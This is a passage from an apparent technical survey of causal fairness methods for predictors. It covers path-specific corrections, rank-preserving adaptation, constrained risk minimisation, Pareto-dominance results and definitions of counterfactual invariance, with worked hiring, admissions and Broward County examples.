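In a nonlinear model, we can't recover the background terms by subtraction, so Chiappa trains a neural network to infer plausible background terms for each person, draws 500 samples of them, recomputes the features for each sample and averages the predictions. If the model fits badly, some of the influence of sex ends up in the inferred background terms and remains after the correction. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for differences between men's and women's background terms.

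On the Adult census data, accuracy was 82.7% without a correction, 81.2% with the correction but no penalty, and 73.4% with the largest penalty. Chiappa regards about 78% as the accuracy of a fair predictor, because histograms of the background terms looked similar for men and women at that level. Similar histograms are weaker evidence than an estimate of the effect remaining in the predictions.

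The same experiments help explain why the 2018 repair did so badly on these data. The 2018 method was 73.8% accurate with a limit too loose to constrain anything and 73.4% accurate with the strict limit. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from averaging over marital status, education and work rather than from removing the effect.

### Keeping each person's rank

Plečko and Meinshausen make a similar correction without assuming a particular form for the equations. In their example, a bank predicts whether people will repay a loan, and sex affects both education and salary. If a woman is better educated than 60% of women, they give her the education of a man who is better educated than 60% of men. They then find her salary's rank among women with her actual education, and give her the salary at the same rank among men with her adapted education.

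The general procedure is:

1. Set A to 0 for everyone and leave the resolving variables R unchanged.
2. Go through the other variables that A affects, working from causes to effects. For each person, find the quantile of their value among people whose direct causes have the same values.
3. Replace the value with the one at the same quantile when the direct causes take their adapted values.
4. Train any predictor on the adapted data, and adapt new cases in the same way.

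Step 2 includes the outcome Y in the training data, which matters when there are resolving variables. Suppose R differs between the groups but has no effect on Y, while an unresolved feature X affects Y. If we adapt X but not Y, the outcomes still contain a gap between the groups that the adapted X no longer explains. A regression will then give weight to R because R helps predict a person's group. Adapting Y removes the gap that R would otherwise explain.

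The method has to make random choices when a variable has only a few values. In the hiring example, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 had the qualification. If the qualification were not a resolving variable, the method would treat a randomly chosen 60% of the unqualified people in group 1 as qualified, to bring the group's total to 80%. Two people with identical records could therefore get different predictions.

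The method assumes that people would keep their rank if they changed groups, which no experiment can test. Only the guarantee about each individual depends on this assumption. Plečko and Meinshausen show that, even if it is wrong, the predictions have the same distribution for either value of A when R is held fixed, provided the causal graph is right and nothing confounds A.

### The best predictor under the constraint

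Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, change the predictions directly. They look for the function of A, R and C with the smallest mean squared error among those with no disallowed effect. The constraint concerns Ŷ in the population that new cases come from, so there is no need to average over features. For the NDE bypassing R, the solution is

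Ŷ* = Ŷ − NDE × D / (mean of D²)

Here Ŷ is the best unconstrained prediction, E[Y | A, R, C], and D depends on the person:

- in group 1, D = P(R | A = 0, C) / [P(A = 1 | C) × P(R | A = 1, C)]
- in group 0, D = −1 / P(A = 0 | C)

D measures how much the NDE responds to a change in the predictions for one kind of person, relative to how common such people are. For group 1, D is the weight from the inverse-probability estimator. The solution changes predictions most where doing so reduces the effect most.

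In the hiring example with equal groups, the NDE is −0.10. D is 3.2 for qualified and 0.8 for unqualified people in group 1, and −2 for everyone in group 0. The mean of D² is 4.72, which gives:

| | Unconstrained prediction | Constrained prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 without the qualification | 0.200 | 0.158 |
| Group 0 with the qualification | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Group 1 without the qualification | 0.100 | 0.117 |
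| Group 1 with the qualification | 0.500 | 0.568 |

The new NDE is 0.8 × 0.010 − 0.2 × 0.041 = 0. The average prediction does not change, because the increases for group 1 balance the decreases for group 0. The mean squared error rises by NDE² / (mean of D²) = 0.0021. Giving everyone the predictions for group 0 would also remove the effect, but would raise the error by 0.0050.

As in the repaired distribution p*, a penalty for unqualified members of group 1 offsets an advantage for qualified ones. A predictor that ignored group membership and used the overall hiring rate at each level of qualification would have neither. It would raise the error by 0.0023, about 6% more than the constrained optimum. For most employers, the extra error would be small compared with the benefit of treating equally qualified people the same.

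The cancellation gets worse when overlap is poor. Suppose only 5% of group 1 had the qualification, with the same hiring rates. D would be 32 for those people, and their constrained prediction would rise from 0.50 to 0.62. For the other 95% of group 1, the penalty would shrink from 10 percentage points to 9.1, yet the NDE would be zero. Nabi and Benkeser notice this pattern and warn that the correction will affect some people much more than others. They suggest checking who those people are and considering constraints that apply within levels of the covariates.

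The method also changes the advice about estimators, because the NDE in the formula has to be the effect in the fitted predictor, which differs from the effect in the data if the outcome model is wrong. In the earlier simulation, the effect was 2.7 in a poor outcome model and about 3.0 in the data. Subtracting 3.0 would leave an effect of −0.3. Nabi and Benkeser's simulations show this problem clearly with inverse-probability weighting and less clearly with the triply robust estimator. With a wrong outcome model but correct models for the attribute and mediators, the plug-in estimator controlled the effect properly.

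All these corrections use each applicant's group to make predictions, and treat people with the same features differently because of it. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who used one of these methods on a hiring test would have to explain why it was not such an adjustment.

### Obligations on both kinds of path

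Removing a disallowed effect does not limit the attribute's influence along allowed paths, so Plečko and Bareinboim want the attribute's influence on the prediction along those paths to match its influence on the recorded outcome. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* starts from two criteria. Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity, and predictive parity requires the outcome to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction. Both can hold only in degenerate cases, such as when the outcome is unrelated to the attribute.

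Plečko and Bareinboim split any violation of predictive parity into two terms. The first is the effect of A on Y among people with a given prediction, which redesigning the predictor cannot change. The second reflects how A changes which people get that prediction, which depends on the predictor's design. The terms cancel only if the predictions reflect the effect that A has on Y.

They then require a fair predictor to satisfy statistical parity along disallowed paths and predictive parity along allowed ones. This requirement reduces to statistical parity if every path is disallowed and to predictive parity if every path is allowed. Other choices of which paths count as business necessity give criteria between these two.

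In one test on the Broward County data, they suppose that a court allows only the differences due to age and sex. If White defendants were non-White but otherwise unchanged, the county's predictor would rate them high-risk more often, by 6 percentage points (plus or minus 3). The effect on actual reoffending was −0.1 points (plus or minus 2.6), and the effect on a new predictor, after quantile adaptation, was −0.7 (plus or minus 1.1). The contribution of age and sex did not differ significantly between the outcome and either predictor. The new predictor therefore passed the test, and the county's failed because of the direct effect of race.

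The obligation on allowed paths rules out too little influence as well as too much, and ruling out too little is harder to defend as a matter of fairness. If the fire service gave its fitness test too little weight, it would narrow the difference between men and women but hire less capable firefighters. Fit applicants of either sex could complain, but mainly about accuracy.

### When both obligations can be met

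Most of these definitions compare two values of the attribute, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use slopes instead. Along a disallowed path, the product of the arrows' slopes must be zero. Along an allowed path, each slope must match the corresponding slope in the real process. Both conditions apply at every combination of inputs, so opposite effects on different people cannot cancel out.

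They prove when a predictor can satisfy both conditions for a disallowed arrow A → Y and an allowed arrow R → Y. It can do so if and only if

∂²E[Y | A, R, C] / ∂A ∂R = 0

which means that A and R do not interact. If the prediction does not vary with A, its slope in R cannot vary with A either. That slope has to match the outcome's, so the outcome's slope cannot vary with A. Conversely, without an interaction the expected outcome is a sum g(R, C) + h(A, C), and we get a fair predictor by setting A to the same constant for everyone.

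The original hiring example meets a version of this condition that uses differences instead of slopes, because the qualification adds 40 percentage points in both groups. When the employer penalises only qualified members of group 1, the qualification adds 40 points in one group and 30 in the other, so no predictor can satisfy both obligations.

Setting A to a constant also differs from leaving it out of the regression. Leaving it out raised the qualification's coefficient from 40 to 43 points. Edström and colleagues saw a larger distortion in a simulation where the outcome depended on an attribute with coefficient −1 and on two correlated features with coefficients of 1. When they removed only the attribute's direct influence, the features' coefficients fell to about 0.5 because the features absorbed the missing effect.

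Their algorithm first trains an unconstrained neural network and makes a copy. It then adjusts the copy to stay close to the original predictions, with one penalty for any slope along a disallowed arrow and another for changing the slopes along allowed arrows. If the attribute interacts with an allowed variable, the weights on the penalties determine the compromise. They tried this on the Broward County data, with race, sex and age as protected attributes and with paths through prior offences and the current charge allowed:

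| Predictor | Accuracy | Slopes along disallowed arrows | Change in slopes along allowed arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on disallowed arrows only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalties | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Race and sex have two values in these data, so a small slope does not guarantee a small effect. With both penalties, the slope for race was 0.02, but switching race changed the score by 0.08 on average, with an interval up to 0.23. Edström and colleagues recommend penalising the actual difference if that is what matters.

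### The cost of each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy is lost by removing each effect. Let S be the set of effects already removed and S′ a larger set. The path-specific excess loss is

PSEL(S → S′) = expected loss of the best predictor without S′ − expected loss of the best predictor without S

The loss can be squared error, for example. Each "best predictor" must also match the outcome's effects along allowed paths, which are the effects that have not been removed. If we remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time, the excess losses from each step add up to the total excess loss, because the expected loss at each intermediate stage is added once and subtracted once.

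A linear example shows where the cost comes from. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, R = βA + U_R and Y = αA + γR + U_Y, where U_R has variance σ². Removing the direct effect and then the indirect effect costs

- direct: α²/2
- indirect: β²γ²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ²

(The printed formula has αβγ/2, which is a slip. The predictors in this example also have no constant term, and adding one would halve every term except γ²σ².)

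The term γ²σ² is the error added by losing the information in R that is unrelated to A. A linear predictor has to ignore R to make the indirect effect zero by itself. Using R − βA instead, as Chiappa's correction would, keeps that information and makes the combined effect zero, but changing A with R held fixed would still change the prediction. The added error therefore depends on whether the effects have to be zero separately or only in total.

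The cost assigned to each effect also depends on the order of removal. If we removed the indirect effect first, αβγ would count as part of the cost of the direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint cost.

For predictions of reoffending in Broward County, accuracy is how often a score ranks someone who reoffends above someone who doesn't. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered accuracy by about 12%, and removing the spurious effect lowered it by about 6%. Removing the direct effect barely changed accuracy, as expected, because race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. Removing the indirect effect narrowed the racial gap by 5 percentage points and removing the spurious effect narrowed it by 3, so removing the spurious effect narrowed the gap more for each unit of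 accuracy lost.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is partly true by definition, since no constrained predictor can be more accurate than the best unconstrained one. They also score predictions against recorded outcomes, so a predictor that reproduces the effects of biased policing counts as more accurate.

### Policies that everyone would reject

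Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel reach a harsher conclusion about decisions in their 2022 paper *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that policies satisfying several causal definitions of fairness are almost always Pareto dominated, meaning that another feasible policy does better by every stakeholder's standards. Their running example is a college with a limited number of places. The theorem assumes that:

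- Each stakeholder assigns a value to admitting a student with given features, and judges a policy by the total value of the students it admits.
- Stakeholders agree about which students are worth admitting at all, and about how to rank students within each group. They may disagree about how much weight to give to group membership itself.
- These values vary continuously, so there are no large blocks of tied students.

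For example, every stakeholder might value academic preparation, and some might also value diversity. The policies that are not dominated then set a cutoff for each group and admit everyone above it. Any other policy rejects some students while admitting others from the same group whom every stakeholder ranks lower, so every stakeholder would prefer to swap them. But a few cutoffs leave little freedom to satisfy a fairness criterion that imposes several equations. For almost every distribution of features and counterfactuals, no set of undominated cutoffs satisfies all the equations.

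The theorem covers three criteria. Counterfactual equalized odds requires decisions to be independent of group among people who would have the same outcome if admitted. Conditional principal fairness requires this independence among people who match on their outcome under each possible decision and on chosen covariates. Path-specific fairness requires that changing the attribute along the disallowed paths not change the average decision among people with the same values of chosen covariates. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path is disallowed and the chosen covariates are all the features.

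An example with two equally qualified women applying for one job shows how this applies to path-specific fairness. The first has four years of unbroken employment and would have had five if she were a man. The second has three and would have had eight. If the path through employment is disallowed, a policy based on the corrected features (five and eight years) selects the second woman. If all the stakeholders value longer actual employment, they prefer the first woman and would all reject the policy.

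The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution, and although the exceptions are negligible among all possible distributions, they include cases an analyst might naturally assume. If everyone would lose exactly two years by being a woman, correcting for that loss would not change the ranking among women. It would amount to a lower cutoff for women, which is not dominated if some stakeholder wants a cutoff that low. If an exam result is the only feature apart from sex, and only the direct path is disallowed, a single cutoff for everyone has no direct effect and need not be dominated.

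Requiring only that the NDE of A on the decision be zero is also weaker than the theorem's criterion. This requirement is a single equation, so an employer with two groups and a fixed number of places can satisfy it by raising one group's cutoff and lowering the other's. The resulting policy can be efficient, but it may still treat individuals differently along the disallowed paths.

A second theorem applies when the chosen covariates are all the features, as in counterfactual fairness. Suppose a student with any given features could have had any other features if they had belonged to another group. For the students with the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance of their counterfactual versions. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it equals the maximum, so the college must admit everyone with the same probability. With path-specific fairness,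 decisions can still depend on features that the disallowed paths do not affect. The theorem does not apply to Chiappa's linear correction, because each person's background terms determine a single counterfactual version.

### Which goals count

One reply to the dominance theorem is that it leaves out the goals that would justify the constraint. Someone might prefer the woman who lost five years of employment because she should not suffer for an interruption that a man would not have had. That person ranks the two women differently from everyone in the theorem, so the assumption of agreement within groups fails. Others may object to a decision based on race even if it produces a better student body. The theorem omits this objection because the value of admitting a student with given features does not include how the college reached its decision.

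The within-group ranking may also be wrong. If supervisors rate mothers too harshly, predicted performance will understate the value of hiring a woman whose career was interrupted. Stakeholders who rely on those ratings could then agree and still be mistaken.

These replies do not help someone who adopts a causal constraint mainly to increase diversity. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' admissions example, the constrained policies can produce a class that is less prepared and less diverse than the college could have admitted without them. A college that wants more diversity would do better to choose its cutoffs directly. A causal constraint makes more sense for an employer who thinks applicants have a claim not to be treated differently along certain causal paths, and who will accept worse results on other goals to respect that claim.

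## Counterfactual invariance of a predictor

Most of the constraints so far limit an average effect or the effects along chosen paths. Counterfactual invariance is stricter. It requires a predictor's output to stay the same when the attribute changes, even if that change also alters an applicant's education, career and everything else downstream. Some researchers define it for every individual and others for groups of people, and the definition determines how much we can learn from data.

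### Three definitions

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from stress tests, in which an engineer changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. A program that rates the sentiment of reviews, for example, should not react when "Mexican food" becomes "Indian food". In the notation used here, they call a predictor counterfactually invariant if

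Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1) for every person

or, strictly, with probability 1.

The definition of counterfactual fairness in Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), *Counterfactual Fairness*, compares distributions instead. For people with attribute a and features x, and for any other value a′ of the attribute, it requires

P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) for every y

The features after the bar are the ones people actually have. We use them to learn about each person's background terms, but we do not hold them fixed when the attribute changes.

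Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, let the analyst choose a set W of observed variables and require

P(Ŷ(1) = y | W = w) = P(Ŷ(0) = y | W = w) for every y and w

If W contains the attribute and all the features, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. If W is empty, only the distribution of predictions over the whole population has to stay the same.

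Veitch and colleagues' definition is the strongest, since if nobody's output changes, no group's distribution can change either. Counterfactual fairness comes next, and it implies invariance for any smaller W, because a group that shares the values in W is a mixture of people with different features, and the distribution stays the same for each combination of features. The converse fails because effects on different people can cancel out, as with the two recruiters who treated women in opposite ways.

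*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that the two stronger definitions are equivalent for most predictors. If a predictor computes its output from A and X without randomness, everyone with the same A and X gets the same output. Their counterfactual output can have the same distribution as their actual output only if it always equals that value. The definitions differ if the predictor adds fresh random noise each time, and Kusner and colleagues think it is unclear whether such noise would be unfair.

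An outcome can satisfy the weaker definitions but violate these ones for every individual. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, U is a fair coin flip and the outcome is A XOR U, which is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they are the same. The outcome is 1 half the time for either value of A, but changing A reverses it for every individual.

Suppose half of all applicants would take a statistics course if they were women but not if they were men, and the other half would do the opposite. A predictor that accepts everyone who took the course accepts half of the men and half of the women. If W contains only the applicant's sex, the distribution of the predictions is invariant, even though every applicant would have got the opposite result as a member of the other sex. If W also contains whether the applicant took the course, the distribution is no longer invariant, because a woman who took it is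 certain to be accepted as a woman and certain to be rejected as a man.

None of the three definitions holds a resolving variable in place, so whether they make the NDE zero is a separate question.

### Building an invariant predictor

The simplest way to satisfy all three definitions is to use only features that the attribute does not affect. Many applications have few such features, so Kusner and colleagues also allow predictors to use estimates of people's background terms.

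They illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. Only aggressive driving causes accidents. A simple linear version is

- X = A + U
- Y = U

where X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. A regression of Y on X alone charges members of the group more, since changing A changes X. A regression on both X and A gives the prediction X − A, which equals U and does not respond to race. In this example, the insurer has to use race in order to be counterfactually fair. If race also affected accidents directly, the same regression would include that effect and would no longer be fair.

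Kusner and colleagues also predicted first-year grades for 21,790 US law students. The typical error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.918 when they used only the parts of college grades and entrance test scores that race and sex did not explain, and 0.929 when they used an estimate of a single hidden variable called "knowledge". The last two errors are about 5% and 6% higher than the error with all the features. But the last two predictors are fair only if the causal models behind them are right, and Kusner and colleagues say that even experiments could not fully verify such models.

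### What independence can show

When the features respond to the attribute, nobody observes both Ŷ(0) and Ŷ(1) for the same person, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data. They find that these consequences depend on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features.

When a predictor estimates how many readers will find a product review helpful, the features cause the outcome, because the text of the review influences how readers vote. If hidden common causes link the attribute and the outcome, but selection into the data does not, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of the attribute, a criterion known as demographic parity. When a predictor infers a film's star rating from a review, the outcome causes the features, because reviewers write what they think of the film. An invariant predictor's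 output must then be independent of the attribute among cases with the same outcome, a criterion known as equalised odds.

Veitch and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalizes violations of whichever condition applies. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to improve invariance or may discard useful information.

Fawkes and Evans derive the more general rule that an invariant output must be independent of the attribute A given any valid adjustment set. A set of variables S is a valid adjustment set if averaging over S, as in the adjustment formula, gives the true effect of A on the output. For example, if the baseline covariates C include every common cause of A and Ŷ, the output cannot depend on A among people with the same C.

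A predictor that fails such a test is not invariant. Passing it is much less informative. Suppose there is no confounding and a predictor accepts half of each group. There are four kinds of people:

- those it would accept in either group
- those it would reject in either group
- those it would accept only in group 0
- those it would accept only in group 1.

The acceptance rates are equal as long as the last two kinds are equally common. The data would look the same whether they made up none of the population or all of it. Fawkes and Evans build this example into larger models to prove that no set of conditional independences bounds how many people's outputs would change.

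The acceptance rate can limit the share of people who would get a different result in the other group. If a fraud detector flags 2% of each group, that share is at most 4%. This isn't very reassuring, however, since the 4% could include everyone the detector flags.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor can be invariant only if it ignores every input that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects all the features, an invariant predictor must give everyone the same output. This is because invariance requires the probabilities in the model to satisfy an exact equation, and if the predictor uses an affected input, they do so only by coincidence.

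In one of their examples, a predictor is invariant by coincidence. Changing the attribute from 0 to 1 adds exactly two points to everyone's test score. The predictor checks only whether the score is even, so its output stays the same although it uses an affected feature. If the change added one point for a few people instead, the predictor would no longer be invariant.

"Almost all" refers to the volume of the space of possible models, which need not match how often such models occur in reality. The theorem concerns exact invariance, so a predictor whose output changed for one person in a million would not count as invariant. The theorem also does not cover continuous features, such as X in the insurance example. X − A is invariant in that example, but only because race shifts X by the same amount for everyone. Using an affected feature requires an assumption about how individuals respond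 to the attribute, and an independence test cannot establish that assumption.

### A sufficient condition

Quinzan and colleagues give conditions under which independence does imply invariance of the distribution given W. They assume that:

- The analyst knows the causal graph.
- S is a valid adjustment set for the joint effect of A and W on the outcome.
- The direct causes of every variable in W, other than A itself, are all in A or W.
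- The equations for these variables are injective in their background terms. With the causes fixed, different background terms always produce different values.

If Ŷ is then independent of A and W together, given S, its distribution given W stays the same when the attribute changes.

Injectivity matters because the negative result relies on hidden differences between people who look identical. In the example with four kinds of people, someone the predictor rejects in group 0 might be a person it would always reject or one it would accept in group 1. Under an injective equation such as L = αA + U, L and A determine U. People with the same values in W therefore also share the background terms behind them, and we can compare them with people in the other group who have the same background terms. Quinzan and colleagues say that injectivity essentially removes the uncertainty about background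 terms, and they note that it holds in the widely used models that add noise to each variable.

Injectivity alone is not enough. The statistics course satisfies it, since an applicant's sex and whether they took the course together reveal which half of the population they belong to. The theorem excludes that predictor because Ŷ must be independent of W as well as A, and Ŷ depends on W if W contains the course.

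This requirement is very demanding. If a predictor has no randomness and takes all its inputs from A, W and S, then once S is fixed, its output is a function of A and W. The output must also be independent of A and W given S, so it cannot vary once S is fixed. The predictor can therefore use only S. In Quinzan and colleagues' examples, the attribute does not affect S, so exact independence reduces to the simple rule of using only features the attribute does not affect. The theorem is consistent with Fawkes and Evans's results, but in these cases it does not provide a new kind of perfectly invariant predictor.

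### Training towards invariance

In practice, Quinzan and colleagues settle for approximate independence. They train a predictor to minimise

prediction error + γ × HSCIC(Ŷ; A, W | S)

HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, measures how far the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and W at each value of S is from what it would be under independence. It works for continuous and categorical variables and is zero only if independence holds. The number γ sets how heavily dependence is penalized. The recommended way to choose γ is to decide first how much accuracy to give up, such as 5%, and then find the largest γ that stays within that limit. This is practical, but the accuracy limit then determines how invariant the predictor becomes.

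They measure invariance itself by varying the attribute for each person, calculating the variance of the resulting predictions, and averaging this variance over people. If someone's prediction would be 0.4 with one value of the attribute and 0.6 with another, and the values are equally common, that person's variance is 0.01. In simulations where they knew the true counterfactuals, the average variance fell as HSCIC fell, even with a 50-dimensional attribute. The penalty made training between two and several hundred times slower.

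They also tried the method on the Adult census data, predicting high incomes with gender and age as the protected attributes. W contained marital status, education, occupation, working hours, type of employer and the remaining features. As γ increased, the variance approached zero, while accuracy dropped at first and then levelled off. The predictor was more accurate than Chiappa's path-specific method, which allows some of the attribute's influence and so has a different aim. When the variance was near zero, the predictor was about as accurate as one using only unaffected features, as we would expect if the penalty had pushed it towards using only S.

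Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for the people in Adult. Quinzan and colleagues generated them from a causal model that they estimated with neural networks, so the experiment shows that the predictor is nearly invariant in that model. If the model or the assumed graph is wrong, changing a person's gender or age might still change the prediction in reality.

Later work has mostly looked for better penalties. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called CIRCE and tests it on Quinzan and colleagues' benchmarks. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) uses conditional distance correlation, which is also zero only under conditional independence. It addresses problems where the outcome causes the features, as when an animal's species determines how it looks in a photo. It penalises any dependence between the output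 and unwanted variables, such as the background, among examples with the same outcome.

Kavak and colleagues compared the three penalties on images. All three did about equally well at estimating the pose of a face despite misleading lighting, and at locating a shape. On simulated three-dimensional objects, DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC, and CIRCE did poorly. DISCO has fewer settings to tune, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of examples in each training batch, compared with the square for the others.

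These tests measured prediction error on images without the misleading association, not whether individual outputs would change. The condition also assumes the recorded outcome is correct, so a predictor that perfectly reproduced biased arrest records would satisfy it.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity is easy to check and needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if the background variables it uses are independent of the attribute. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as a background variable U, and define a new predictor that returns U. Changing the attribute does not change U, so the new predictor is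 counterfactually fair.

Ricardo Silva, who coauthored the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects the second argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He objects that calling a quantity a background variable does not make it one. The predictor still computes its output from features that may respond to the attribute.

His counterexample is a standardised score. Suppose there is no confounding and test scores are normally distributed, with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 in group 0, and mean 450 and standard deviation 80 in group 1. The predictor subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so its output has the same distribution in both groups and satisfies parity.

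Now consider someone in group 0 who scored 600, which gives an output of 1. What they would have scored in group 1 depends on the correlation ρ between people's scores in the two situations:

| ρ | Average score in group 1 for such people | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 490 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 450 | 0 |
| −1 | 370 | −1 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. We cannot estimate ρ, even by assigning people to groups at random, because no dataset contains both scores for the same person. With these distributions, ρ = 1 is the same as Plečko and Meinshausen's assumption that people keep their rank. The algorithm that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend standardises predictions within each group in much the same way, so its counterfactual fairness depends on a similar assumption.

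The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. They show that if they can choose the model themselves, every predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under some model, though that model may not describe the real applicants. Silva is right that this does not make the criteria equivalent. But the result is a good reason to distrust developers who report counterfactual fairness under a model they chose for convenience, since they may have established little more than parity.

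Counterfactual fairness also implies parity only under certain assumptions. In Broward County, for example, a risk score based only on age would be counterfactually fair with respect to race, but it would violate parity if the racial groups' ages differed in a way that affected their scores. Path-specific criteria are even less closely tied to parity. In the original hiring example, a predictor that accepted everyone with the qualification would be considered fair by anyone who accepted the path through the qualification, but it would accept 80% of group 0 and only 50% of group 1.

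## When a predictor's natural direct effect is zero

Counterfactual invariance lets every feature respond to a change in the attribute, while the natural direct effect keeps the resolving variables R at their baseline values. For a predictor, the effect that bypasses R is

NDE = mean of Ŷ(1, R(0)) − mean of Ŷ(0)

Several properties of a predictor guarantee that this is zero. Others, including counterfactual invariance, look as if they should but don't.

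### Four sufficient conditions

The simplest sufficient condition is that every directed path from A to Ŷ passes through R. If we hold R at any value r and change A from 0 to 1, any other variable can change only if one of its direct causes changes. We could therefore trace any change in Ŷ back through its causes to A, along a path that avoids R. No such path exists, so Ŷ(1, r) = Ŷ(0, r) for every person and every r.

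That equation is a sufficient condition in its own right. It is invariance with R held fixed, which Plečko and Meinshausen call strong resolved fairness. If it holds for every r, it holds for the value R(0) that each person would have had at the baseline:

Ŷ(1, R(0)) = Ŷ(0, R(0)) = Ŷ(0)

The difference is zero for each person, so the average is zero too. A predictor can meet this condition even if some path avoids R. In the earlier hiring example, women lost six points because of their shorter spells of employment. If the score also gave every woman six extra points, the two effects would cancel for each of them.

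It can also be enough for averages to match. Suppose that, within each level of the baseline covariates C,

E[Ŷ(1, r) | C = c] = E[Ŷ(0, r) | C = c] for every r

Suppose also that, given C, R(0) is independent of Ŷ(1, r), which is cross-world independence, and of Ŷ(0, r). Then among people with C = c,

mean of Ŷ(1, R(0)) = Σ_r E[Ŷ(1, r) | c] × P(R(0) = r | c)
= Σ_r E[Ŷ(0, r) | c] × P(R(0) = r | c)
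= mean of Ŷ(0)

The first and last lines use independence, and the middle line uses the matching averages. Averaging over C gives an NDE of zero.

The remaining condition is the one an auditor can partly check in records. If E[Ŷ | A, R, C] does not depend on A, and the mediation formula applies to Ŷ, the NDE is zero. The formula is a weighted average of the differences

E[Ŷ | A = 1, r, c] − E[Ŷ | A = 0, r, c]

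and all of these are zero. The auditor compares the average predictions for the two groups among people with the same R and C.

Each condition also makes the NDE from 1 to 0 zero, as long as any assumptions about independence and overlap hold in that direction too. A constraint on the NDE from 0 to 1 does not guarantee that the NDE from 1 to 0 is zero.

### Why records alone cannot settle it

Comparing predictions in this way does not contradict the proof by Kilbertus and colleagues that we cannot always detect unresolved discrimination from the joint distribution alone. We can see this in their two models, where the prediction equals the resolving variable X₁ for everyone, so it does not depend on A once we know X₁.

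The predictor that uses only X₁ has an NDE of zero. In the second model, A affects X₂, and both X₁ and the prediction equal A + X₂. This predictor does not use X₁, so holding X₁ fixed does not block any of A's effect on the prediction. Changing A from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the prediction directly and about 1.5 on average through X₂, so the NDE is about 3.5.

The mediation formula would also give zero in the second model, but it does not apply there because X₂ is a common cause of X₁ and Ŷ. We can't fix this by treating X₂ as a baseline covariate, since A affects it. We can compare predictions using only the joint distribution, but whether the comparison identifies the NDE depends on causal assumptions, which differ between the two models.

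Demographic parity and equalised odds can also hold while A affects Ŷ along a disallowed path. The comparison amounts to demographic parity for average predictions when there are no resolving variables or covariates, and to equalised odds when the recorded outcome itself counts as resolving.

In the second model, a developer could replace the sum A + X₂ in the code with X₁. No output would change for any real person, but the NDE would fall from 3.5 to zero. This works only if one available feature is an exact function of the others. The substitution is also a reason to ask whether a feature with the attribute built into it should have counted as a resolving variable.

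### Invariance through cancellation

Suppose that being in group 1 raises an unresolved feature X by one point and lowers the resolving variable R by one point, and that the predictor adds them:

- X = A + U
- R = −A + V
- Ŷ = X + R

The two A's cancel, so Ŷ = U + V, and changing a person's group would not change their output. The predictor therefore satisfies every definition of counterfactual invariance in the previous section. But if A changes from 0 to 1 while R stays at its baseline value, the output becomes Ŷ(1, R(0)) = 1 + U + V, so the NDE is 1 and the NIE is −1.

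An invariant predictor has a total effect of zero. Because the NDE and NIE add up to the total effect, the predictor has a direct effect exactly when it has an indirect effect of the opposite sign. If R is a fair job requirement, this predictor gives members of group 1 an extra point unrelated to their qualifications. Someone who thinks R reflects earlier discrimination might welcome the extra point as compensation, but they should not have classified R as resolving.

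Veitch and colleagues characterise an invariant predictor as one that depends only on the part of the features that the attribute does not affect, which in this example is the sum X + R. The sum stays the same only when both features can change with the attribute, but the NDE holds one of them fixed.

Exact cancellation is rare when all the variables are discrete. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all such models, an invariant predictor ignores every input that the attribute affects. For a given predictor that uses an affected input, they write the condition that nobody's output changes as a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the background terms. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so they need only one model in which someone's output changes. They choose one where A switches the affected input between two values that the predictor treats differently,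 and everything else stays the same. There are finitely many predictors when the variables are discrete, so the exceptions are negligible even when combined. Outside the exceptions, no path leads from A to an invariant predictor, so its NDE is zero.

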